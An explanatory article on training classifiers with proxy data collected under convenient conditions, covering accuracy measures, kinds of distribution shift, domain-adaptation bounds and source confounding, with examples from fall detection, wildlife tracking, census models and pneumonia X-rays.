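# Proxy training data: when data from convenient conditions can replace data from the target condition

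## What is proxy training data, and why is it used?

Proxy training data are labelled examples that developers gather under convenient conditions and use instead of, or alongside, examples from the conditions where a classifier will be used. The practice is common in many fields. Small hospitals adopt risk scores built on a larger hospital's patients, ecologists build behaviour detectors from recordings of captive animals, and engineers build fall detectors for older people from recordings of young volunteers dropping onto mats. The terms vary between fields. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) uses "proxy" and "gold" data, *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) uses "surrogate" and "real" data, and other papers use "source" and "target".

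A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (Karr and Ruane, 2026), the inputs are DNA fragments 101 letters long, and the classes are the three viruses a fragment may have come from. Training means adjusting the rule so that its outputs match the known labels of a set of examples, the training data, as closely as possible. The simplest fall detectors have only one number to adjust, the acceleration above which the alarm goes off, while a neural network has thousands or billions.

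Karr and Ruane treat a classifier's training data and the data it is later applied to as separate components, either of which can cause problems. The target condition is the one in which the classifier will be used, and target data are examples drawn from that condition. For a fall detector, the target condition is an older person wearing a sensor on the belt during daily life. The proxy data usually come from healthy young people who fall deliberately.

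### Why developers settle for a proxy

The most general reason to use proxy data is cost. According to the review *Towards automated behaviour monitoring in wildlife*, labelling the movements of wild animals can require boats, vehicles and radio tracking. Jain and colleagues list three cheaper sources: public datasets, data that the same group collected in other circumstances (such as at another site), and synthetic data from a generative model.

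Some events are so rare that waiting to record them is impractical. Roughly 30% of people over 65 fall at least once a year, but *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) estimates that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of recording. With a battery that lasts ten days, sensors would have to be fitted and collected 10,000 times.

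Asking older people to fall so that researchers can record it is dangerous. When Sucerquia, López and Vargas-Bonilla (2017) built *SisFall*, a public collection of falls, a sports physician advised against it, so 23 adults aged 19 to 30 and one 60-year-old judo expert fell onto safety mats instead. The team's own survey had found that falls on stairs were common, but the team left them out because they were too risky even for the young volunteers. The proxy data therefore lack a type of fall that will occur when the detector is in use.

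Privacy can make target data unavailable even when there is plenty of it. To test an assistant that handles personal information, *AirGapAgent* (2024) used user profiles invented by a language model instead of real people's records. This was for evaluation, but the same reasoning applies to training. Bastani notes that in medicine, regulation may forbid hospitals from combining their patient data, in which case a small hospital receives only a finished model and some summary statistics from the large one.

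Finally, some labels can only be collected in a controlled setting. In *Machine learning goes wild*, Rast, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) put motion-sensing collars on two captive foxes chosen because they did not fear visitors. A radio signal marked the start of each 3.3-second recording, and an observer wrote down what the fox was doing. Nobody can do that with a wild fox that hides from people. In the review, 49% of the wildlife studies that trained on labelled data took their labels from captive animals.

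Several of these reasons often apply at once. A recent example is the probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, which developers use to monitor the model's conversations. Checkervarty (2026) points out in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that labelled conversations are scarce for the things that most need monitoring, so developers usually have another language model write them.

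### Three ways to use proxy data

The simplest approach is to train on proxy data alone. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, trained probes on them, and tested the probes on six datasets from other sources. Developers sometimes do this even when they have a few target examples, and Bastani gives the statistical reason. A model fitted to a small target sample has no systematic error, but it has high variance, so another sample of the same size would have produced a noticeably different model. A model fitted to a large proxy sample is more stable, but it has a systematic error because the proxy differs from the target. If that error is small, the proxy model can predict the target better than the target model does.

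Developers can also mix the two kinds of data. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment datasets improved a probe first trained on synthetic conversations. With 256 deployment examples, the synthetic conversations still helped, but less.

Proxy data can also be used only to choose between models, not to train them. The data then only need to identify which candidate will be best in the target condition, not predict how accurate it will be there. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of turning a probe's word-by-word readings into one score, and chose the design with the best average performance on their development sets. Those sets were close proxies, since they came from four of the six test sources, but a different design did slightly better on the final tests.

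### Proxy examples and proxy labels

In the literature, "proxy" can also mean a substitute for the thing to be predicted, chosen because it is easier to record, even when the data come from exactly the right people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes the standard case. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted health care costs, not illness. Because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* classifies this problem as "label bias".

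The two problems need different remedies. More records from the same health systems would only have made the cost predictions more exact, because the label measured the wrong thing. A fall detector trained on volunteers has correct labels, since the volunteers did go down, but its examples come from the wrong people in the wrong circumstances. Recordings of real falls would help directly. Proxy data, as defined at the start, are substitutes for the examples, not the labels.

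Bastani treats both under one set of equations in *Predicting with Proxies* and gives an example of each. A travel site that learns from clicks when it wants purchases has a proxy label. In data from Expedia, a high price put people off buying far more than it put them off clicking, so recommendations based on clicks would lean towards hotels that customers look at but do not book. A small hospital that borrows a diabetes score from a large one has proxy examples, because the outcome is the same but the patients differ. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since borrowed examples also reflect the recording habits of the place they came from. Bastani found that hospitals recorded obesity as a diagnosis at different rates for patients of similar body mass, and that doctors differed in how readily they ordered the fasting test behind one of the diagnoses.

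### Measures of accuracy

We can define the measures using a hypothetical classifier tested on 1,000 proxy examples. Half of the examples are positive, meaning they belong to the class the classifier is supposed to flag.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 hits | 100 false alarms | 575 |
| Not flagged | 25 misses | 400 correct rejections | 425 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

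Sensitivity, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, here 475 of 500, or 95%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it leaves unflagged, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags, here the other 20%. Accuracy is the share of all examples that the classifier gets right, here 875 of 1,000, or 87.5%. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged examples that are actually positive, here 475 of 575, or 82.6%.

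Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one class. Precision and accuracy also depend on the proportion of positives and negatives in the test set, and whoever assembled the one in this table chose an even split. Definitions of accuracy vary too. Sucerquia and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the invented classifier, that gives the same 87.5%, but only because the two classes are the same size.

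Most classifiers give each case a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but raises more false alarms, so a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values describes only one threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

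A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold that matters. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues chose had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development sets. But on the test data, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations when the threshold was set so that only 1% of harmless ones raised an alarm.

### Internal and external tests

An internal test uses examples held back from the training source, while an external test uses examples collected separately from another source, ideally the target condition. If the 1,000 examples in the table are held-back proxy data, 87.5% is an internal result.

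Internal tests are useful for exposing a classifier that has fitted too closely to the particular examples in its training set. Karr and Ruane tested theirs on 6,000 DNA fragments made with the same simulation software as the training fragments, a set they describe as "effectively a clone" of the training data. One of their four classifiers, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote), was right on 91.8% of the training fragments and about 86% of the new ones, and the lower figure is the better estimate of its accuracy on fragments of that kind.

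An internal test cannot detect a difference between the population the proxy examples come from, P, and the target population, Q. It estimates the classifier's error rate on P and uses no data from Q. The result would be the same 87.5% whether Q were identical to P or so different that the classifier was wrong every time. A larger internal test only makes the estimate of the error on P more precise.

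The fox study shows that an internal test may give little warning of failure in the target condition. Rast and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 70% of the captive recordings and tested them on the other 30%. They measured agreement with the observer by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The random forest scored 0.82, a support vector machine (which separates classes by drawing boundaries between them) 0.78, and a neural network 0.85. On nine wild foxes, the first two failed to pick out distinct behaviours, while the neural network gave plausible results for most animals. The network's lead of only 0.03 over the forest in the internal test was little indication of this difference. The evidence from the wild foxes is weaker than the evidence from the captive ones because nobody had watched the wild foxes, so Rast and colleagues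 judged the output by its daily rhythm, its consistency between animals, and its fit with location and movement data.

Measured performance depends on how the data is split, even within a single source. *Limitations of using surrogates for behaviour classification of accelerometer data* used goats as stand-ins for wild ibex and found that performance fell when a model trained on goats was used to classify ibex. It fell further when the test used individuals absent from the training data instead of a random split of recordings. A random split puts recordings of the same animal in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than any real use would be.

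External tests have given mixed results. Bagalà and colleagues ran thirteen published fall detectors on 29 real falls and found an average sensitivity of 57%, far below what the same kinds of detector had achieved on simulated falls. But a later detector trained on laboratory falls, described in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, caught 8 of 10 real falls at a specificity of 99.9%. With only ten falls, an exact 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%, so the result does not prove that the problem had been solved. The researchers attribute this result partly to a more capable learning method and partly to laboratory falls designed to reproduce the circumstances in which older people most commonly fall.

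## Which differences between proxy and target data lower accuracy?

The accuracy a classifier loses between an internal and an external test depends on how the proxy population P differs from the target population Q. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs. In prevalence shift, the classes occur in different proportions. In concept shift, the same input has a different label or a different probability of having that label. The case mix can also change, so that a class contains more borderline examples in Q than in P. These differences affect sensitivity, precision and accuracy in different ways.

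The exact definitions use probabilities. Let x be an input and y its correct label, and write p for probabilities in the proxy population and q for those in the target population. The probability of drawing a particular input together with a particular label factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

For a fall detector, p(x) is how often each pattern of acceleration occurs, and p(y | x) is the chance that a given pattern comes from a fall. In the other factoring, p(y) is how common falls are, and p(x | y) is how often each pattern occurs during falls and during everything else.

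### Covariate shift

In covariate shift, p(x) differs from q(x), but p(y | x) = q(y | x). If a fall detector were trained on young volunteers and used on older people, the shift would be purely covariate if older people moved differently but any given acceleration pattern was equally likely to be a fall in both groups.

Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x. Since the chance of each label is the same in both populations, so is r(x), and only the weights in the average change:

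proxy error = Σ p(x) r(x)  and  target error = Σ q(x) r(x)

Accuracy falls when inputs with large r(x) are more common in the target population than in the proxy data. These are often inputs that the training data did not cover. If the input determines the label and the classifier has learned the correct rule everywhere, r(x) is zero for every input, so changing how often each input occurs cannot lower accuracy.

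For example, suppose the correct rule is to flag body temperatures above 38°C or below 35°C, and nobody in the proxy data is colder than 36°C. The rule "flag anything above 38°C" fits the proxy data perfectly. If 10% of the target population are below 35°C and another 10% are above 38°C, this rule misses half the positives, so sensitivity falls from 100% to 50% and accuracy from 100% to 90%, while precision stays at 100%. A classifier that had learned both halves of the rule would remain 100% accurate on the target population, but both classifiers would score 100% on held-out proxy data.

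Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, created a shift of this kind with US census data. They trained a model to predict whether a person had a job, using only people aged 25 or under, most of whom are still in school and therefore easy to predict. The model was right 66% of the time on the general population, about 17 points less than on held-out young people. A new model trained on more people, of all ages, reached 73%.

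Covariate shift can also lower accuracy without any fault in the classifier. If 60% of people with a certain census record have a job, even the best rule is wrong about 40% of them, so a target population with more such records is harder to classify. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) separate this effect from error caused by training on proxy data by calculating a relative regret. They divide the proxy-trained model's error on the target by the lowest error that a model of the same type could reach there, and subtract one. If the proxy-trained model's error is 30%, the regret is 0.5 when the lowest possible error was 20%, and zero when it was 30%.

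Theoretical work on covariate shift usually also assumes overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target population can also occur in the proxy population. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, note that covariate shift and overlap together are enough to estimate the target error from labelled proxy data and unlabelled target data. They call these assumptions strong and point out that no statistical test can confirm covariate shift. Checking that p(y | x) has stayed the same would require target labels. The temperature example violates overlap, so no amount of proxy data would have revealed the missing half of the rule.

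### Prevalence shift

In prevalence shift, p(y) differs from q(y), but p(x | y) = q(x | y). Positives look like the positives in the proxy data and negatives like the negatives, so sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not change. Accuracy and precision do, because they depend on the share of positives, π:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

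The invented classifier from the previous section had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% on a proxy set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. In a target population with 2% positives, 1,000 examples would give these results:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 hits | 196 false alarms | 215 |
| Not flagged | 1 miss | 784 correct rejections | 785 |
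| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 87.5% to 80.3%, close to the specificity, because nearly all the examples are now negative. Precision falls from 82.6% to 8.8%, or about ten false alarms for every correct one. The classifier would need a specificity of about 98% for half of its alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

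Prevalence shift also changes what a score means. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an example is positive are the odds for the whole population multiplied by a factor that depends on the example's features. If half the proxy data is positive but only 2% of the target population is, the odds are divided by 49. A score that meant a 95% chance of being positive in the proxy data (odds of 19 to 1) then means about a 28% chance in the target population (odds of 19 to 49). A threshold that suited the proxy data is therefore too low for the target.

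Unless the input fully determines the label, prevalence shift changes p(y | x), so it also counts as concept shift in the broad sense. Any method that attributes accuracy losses only to changes in p(x) and p(y | x) will split the effect of a prevalence shift between the two.

### Case mix

A class can keep its share of the data and still become harder to recognise, because the target contains more borderline members of it. If k is the type of case, such as clear or borderline, then

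p(x | y) = Σ p(k | y) p(x | y, k)

When the case mix changes, the proportion of each case type k within a class y, p(k | y), differs between proxy and target data, but each type of case looks the same in both. Unlike prevalence shift, this changes sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the invented classifier catches 95% of clear positives but only 60% of borderline ones. If every positive in the proxy set is clear, sensitivity is 95%. If only 40% of the positives in the target are clear, sensitivity there is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%. With equal classes and specificity still at 80%, accuracy falls to 77% and precision to 78.7%. If positives also make up only 2% of the target, precision falls to about 7%.

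In medicine, a test's measured accuracy can depend on the range of severity among the patients in a study, which researchers call a spectrum effect. Many diagnostic tests measure something that increases as a disease progresses, such as the amount of a protein in the blood. Early studies often compare patients with advanced disease to healthy volunteers. The patients' levels are far above the test's threshold and the volunteers' levels are far below it, so both sensitivity and specificity look high. In ordinary practice, doctors use the test on people with symptoms. Some have the disease at an early stage, with levels near the threshold, and others have a different condition that raises the same protein.

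A test's sensitivity and specificity therefore carry over from one clinic to another only if the case mix stays the same. Prevalence and case mix also tend to change together. General practitioners refer the patients who worry them most, so a specialist clinic sees a higher proportion of people with the disease and more advanced cases among them. Correcting the specialist clinic's figures only for prevalence would still give the wrong precision for general practice.

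These calculations assume a fixed classifier, but training on clear cases can also produce a worse classifier. Many boundaries separate clear positives from clear negatives perfectly, and clear cases alone can't determine which boundary is right for the cases in between.

### Concept shift

In concept shift, p(y | x) differs from q(y | x), so the same input can have different labels in the proxy and target data. Sometimes this happens because people in the target condition define the labels differently. For example, a spam filter trained on mail from people who discard newsletters will misclassify the same newsletters for a user who wants to read them.

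A change in something that the inputs leave out has the same effect. Suppose the label depends on the recorded features x and on an unrecorded feature c. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) p(c | x)

Even if p(y | x, c) is the same everywhere, p(y | x) changes when c is distributed differently. Cai and colleagues showed this by training an employment model on data from West Virginia that left out education. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same record had different chances of having a job in the two states. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. A new model, trained only on West Virginia data but with education included, was right 70% of the time in Maryland.

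How much accuracy a classifier loses on target data depends on whether the more likely label for an input changes. Suppose 90% of the proxy examples with a certain input are positive, so the classifier flags that input. If 60% are positive in the target data, flagging is still the best choice, but it is right 60% of the time instead of 90%. If 30% are positive, flagging is wrong 70% of the time, and collecting more proxy data would only raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Sensitivity, specificity and precision can each rise or fall, and their proxy values don't determine their target values.

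Errors in recording the proxy data can also change the relation between inputs and labels. To simulate such errors, Karr and Ruane randomly replaced letters in the DNA fragments they used for training but left the test fragments unchanged. The accuracy of all four classifiers fell roughly linearly until the probability of replacing each letter reached about 75%. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and the classifiers assigned almost every fragment to the same virus.

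Karr and Ruane had not expected the collapse, but arithmetic may explain where it happened. DNA has four letters, so replacing each letter with 75% probability by one of the other three, chosen uniformly at random, makes all four equally likely and leaves no information about the original. The classifiers agreed with each other more after the collapse than during it because they were wrong in the same way. Agreement between classifiers trained on the same proxy data is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

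### When proxy data make accuracy look too low

Any of these differences can also make the target easier than the proxy. A second hypothetical classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the reverse of the first. Its accuracy is also 87.5% when half the examples are positive, but rises to 94.7% when only 2% are. Its precision falls from 94.1% to 24.6%, so the proxy test underestimates its accuracy on the target but overestimates its precision.

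Case mix can also make accuracy lower on the proxy than on the target, as when developers deliberately collect difficult examples. If only 40% of the positives in a proxy set are clear, a model might have a sensitivity of 74% there but 95% on a target in which all positives are clear. Similarly, a model that predicts employment from census data and was developed on all ages would be more accurate near a college campus, because most people there are young and their employment is easier to predict.

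Mistakes in the proxy labels have a similar effect. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of a test set with two classes, a classifier that is 95% accurate will appear to be only 86% accurate, because its correct answers on the mislabelled examples count as errors.

Differences can also cancel each other out. A harder case mix may offset a favourable change in prevalence, so similar accuracy in internal and external tests does not show that the two populations are alike.

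### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how often a classifier can be wrong in the target condition. For a classifier h chosen from a set of possible classifiers H,

target error of h ≤ proxy error of h + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

An internal test estimates the proxy error. The divergence d(P, Q) measures how much the proxy and target input distributions differ, counting only differences that could affect classifiers in H. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on proxy inputs and at some rate on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of classifiers in H. Estimating the divergence requires inputs from both populations but no labels.

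The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the two populations that any single classifier in H can achieve. When λ is large, as it is under strong concept shift, no classifier in H does well on both populations, and learning from proxy data alone is unlikely to work.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on target data is at most their disagreement rate on proxy data plus half the divergence. On proxy data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their proxy errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its proxy error, plus half the divergence, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors on proxy and target data. When the divergence is estimated from a finite sample, the full theorem adds a margin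 for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The invented classifier has a proxy error of 12.5%. Suppose the largest gap comes from two classifiers that disagree on 10% of proxy inputs and 40% of target inputs, and that λ is 5%. The bound is then 12.5% + 30% + 5% = 47.5%. This guarantees only that the classifier will be right at least 52.5% of the time on target data, barely better than a coin toss, though its actual target error could still be 12.5% or lower.

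The bound is usually too loose to predict a loss of accuracy, partly because the divergence is a worst case. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that it takes the maximum over every pair of classifiers in H, although the developer has already chosen one of the two. A flexible set, such as all neural networks of a certain size, will usually contain some pair that disagrees far more on one population than on the other, even if neither classifier resembles the one in use. A later measure, the disparity discrepancy, fixes the chosen classifier and gives a tighter bound.

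Another obstacle is that nobody can calculate λ without labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that with enough target data to estimate λ accurately, there would be no need to adapt a proxy classifier. In their experiment, they assumed λ was negligible. They trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. To approximate the divergence, they trained another classifier to tell the product types apart. When the proxy data were reviews of books or DVDs, the divergence term alone was well above one half in their approximate bound, so the bound allowed a higher error rate than guessing. Still, product types with a larger approximate divergence from clothing did lead to higher error.

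Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds to check whether later ones were more useful for neural networks, and found that none of the original papers had calculated a complete value. Many of the bounds, including that of Ben-David and colleagues, require a maximum over all classifiers, which is infeasible to compute for a neural network. They calculated four of the more promising types on two tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with chest X-rays, which they constructed to satisfy covariate shift and overlap. In their basic form, all four bounds exceeded 100% error.

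Some of the bounds became informative after Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the calculation. The best bound that needed no target labels used reweighted proxy examples. But they calculated it with the exact weights, which a developer would have to estimate, and its guarantee covers the average of many slightly different networks, not a single one. Bounds that perform poorly under such favourable conditions are unlikely to be reliable in ordinary use.

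Measuring the loss in accuracy can be more informative than calculating a guaranteed limit on it. In *Quantifying and modelling decay in forecast proficiency indicates the limits of transferability*, Gavish, O'Connell and Benton (2017) trained a separate land-cover classifier for each of ten farming areas in England and applied it to the other nine, for a total of 90 transfers. For each pair of areas, they calculated 68 measures of distance in space, time, image colour and environment. The classifiers' agreement with the true land cover fell as each kind of distance increased. The researchers could also use the distances to predict how well a classifier would transfer to or from a new area, and distance in space was the most useful predictor. However, two places that are far apart may differ both in their inputs and in what those inputs mean, so a distance cannot identify the cause of a loss.

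### Dividing an observed loss among its causes

Once developers have some labelled target data, they can investigate the cause directly. The usual calculation, which *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) takes as its starting point, divides the change in error into two parts. With r_P(x) and r_Q(x) for the classifier's error rates on input x in the proxy and target populations,

target error − proxy error = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] r_P(x) + Σ q(x) [r_Q(x) − r_P(x)]

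The sum with r_P(x) alone is the part due to covariate shift. It keeps each input's error rate at its proxy-population value and changes only how often each input occurs. The other sum is the part due to a change in p(y | x), with the inputs distributed as in the target.

This calculation can't be done for inputs that never occur in the proxy population, because r_P(x) is undefined for them. Cai and colleagues therefore compare error rates only on inputs that are reasonably common in both populations. They define a shared distribution proportional to p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], which is small wherever x is rare in either population. They estimate this distribution by training a second classifier to distinguish proxy inputs from target inputs, then giving more weight to examples for which its predictions are less certain.

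Their method divides the loss into three parts. One comes from inputs that the populations share but that are harder than the average proxy input, which is close to a change in case mix. Another comes from a change in p(y | x) for shared inputs. The remainder comes from inputs that are rare or absent in the proxy data. For the census models, the losses in percentage points were:

| Training data and target | Harder shared inputs | Change in p(y \| x) | Inputs rare or absent in proxy |
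|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia without education, used in Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

Cai and colleagues had created the shifts, so they knew the main cause in each case, and the method identified it every time. The division also helps in choosing a remedy. When young people were overrepresented, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the data included no older people, the remedy was to collect data on them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two kinds of input shift is partly arbitrary. The method also fails if the populations have no inputs in common.

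They also used it to explain why DANN, a popular remedy for covariate shift, had failed. DANN trains a neural network to represent proxy and target inputs so similarly that another classifier cannot tell them apart. The proxy data were satellite images from before 2013, and the target data were satellite images from 2016 onwards. An ordinary network lost about 7.4 points, almost all from a shift in its internal features. DANN reduced the loss from feature shift to 1.7 points but introduced a loss of 5.3 points from a change in the relation between features and labels, so the total loss was still about 7 points.

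Liu and colleagues applied the same decomposition to natural shifts in tabular census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. A change in p(y | x) accounted for more than half the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. When an income model trained on California data was applied to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and the change in p(y | x) accounted for 89% of the loss. When a model trained on New York taxi data was applied to Bogotá, accuracy fell by 16.1 points, all because of the change in p(y | x). The researchers had to construct an example in which covariate shift caused the entire loss, by training mostly on young people and testing mostly on older ones.

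These proportions may not apply to other kinds of data. Liu and colleagues suspect that tables are especially prone to concept shift because they omit many factors that affect the outcome, such as local economic conditions. An image or a text usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so p(y | x) can change less. Even among tables, the result depends on which populations are compared. In several standard datasets, models trained on the largest demographic group had only a small relative regret on the smallest one.

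The kind of shift also affects whether proxy data can be used to choose between models. Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings, and measured how closely proxy accuracy predicted target accuracy. A linear fit explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy under the constructed age shift, 19% for the income models moved to Puerto Rico, and only 4% for models of traffic accidents moved from California to Oregon. The model with the highest proxy accuracy is therefore a reasonable choice under covariate shift, but may be a poor one when p(y | x) has changed.

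*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, an August 2025 revision of the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs of populations. Changes in p(y | x) were still the most common kind of shift. Algorithms designed to withstand distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones, and practical details such as the type of model mattered more than the size of the shift an algorithm was designed for.

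Accuracy can also fall much more in a small group than it does on average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore separates the causes of the loss within subgroups, using an expert's choice of the minimum group size and loss worth investigating. Between California and Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found that the relation between census records and income changed most for college graduates working in management, business and education. They suggest collecting new labels from such groups first, instead of sampling the whole target population evenly.

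## What happens when each class comes from a different source?

When positive and negative examples come from different places, a classifier can learn to recognise the place instead of the class. Proxy data are prone to this because developers often take each class from wherever it is easiest to find. To train a disease classifier, for example, they might take positives from a specialist hospital and negatives from a public archive of ordinary X-rays. Any difference between the two collections, such as scanner type or file compression, then predicts the label. Such a difference is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the target condition. Statisticians call the source and the class confounded, because no one can tell from the data alone whether the source or the class explains a difference between the images.

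### How the source can stand in for the class

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. Source A supplies 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, and source B supplies the rest.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Source B | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier flags every case from source A and none from source B. On an internal test where 90% of positives come from source A and 90% of negatives come from source B, its sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all 90%. In a target population where half of each class comes from source A, its accuracy is 50%. If the whole target population resembles source A and only 2% of it is positive, the classifier flags every case and its accuracy is 2%.

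A classifier may rely on the source even when the data also contain a genuine sign of the class. Suppose that 80% of positives and 20% of negatives show the sign, whichever source they come from. In the proxy data, coming from source A multiplies the odds of being positive by 9, and showing the sign multiplies them by 4. The source outweighs the sign when the two conflict, so the most accurate classifier for the proxy data makes the same decisions as one that uses only the source. A classifier that used only the sign would be right 80% of the time in both the proxy data and the target. A developer who compared the two on an internal test with proxy data would choose the source-based classifier, which would score 90%.

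### How easily can a network recognise a source?

In a 2011 experiment called "Name That Dataset", Torralba and Efros mixed images from several collections and trained a classifier that identified with high accuracy which collection each image came from. They also found that a model trained on one collection did poorly on the others.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with three much larger and more varied collections of internet images. They trained a network on a million images from each collection, and it correctly classified 84.7% of new images by collection, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A developer who looks through a dataset for differences between its sources may therefore miss most of what a network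 can use.

Even a small network, with 7,000 parameters, reached 72.4%. When Liu and He shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, a network trained on them still reached 68.4%, so the accuracy did not depend entirely on fine detail such as compression artefacts. As a control, they drew three sets at random from a single collection. A network trained to tell these sets apart did no better than chance on new images, although it could memorise which set each training image belonged to if there were few enough images.

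Researchers have since used the experiment to look for bias in many kinds of data. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists applications to emotion recognition, autonomous vehicles, licence plates and 15 public collections of brain scans. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) examined how the collections differ, including which real-world objects and concepts each one covers.

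A recognisable source is a risk only when the proportion of positive examples differs between sources. If the proportion is the same in every source, recognising the source does not help to predict the label.

### Pneumonia X-rays from several hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a case in which the two classes came mostly from different sources. They had 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Pneumonia was labeled in 1.2% of the NIH X-rays, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and images there were also labeled as pneumonia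 when the report mentioned it only as a possibility.

The researchers trained networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. The AUROC on new images was:

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network trained on both hospitals was about as good as the network trained on that hospital alone. The jointly trained network's internal AUROC of 0.931 looked like a great improvement, but most of the apparent gain came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

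Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network did not need it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, on average about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

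To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had 10,000 from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
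| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

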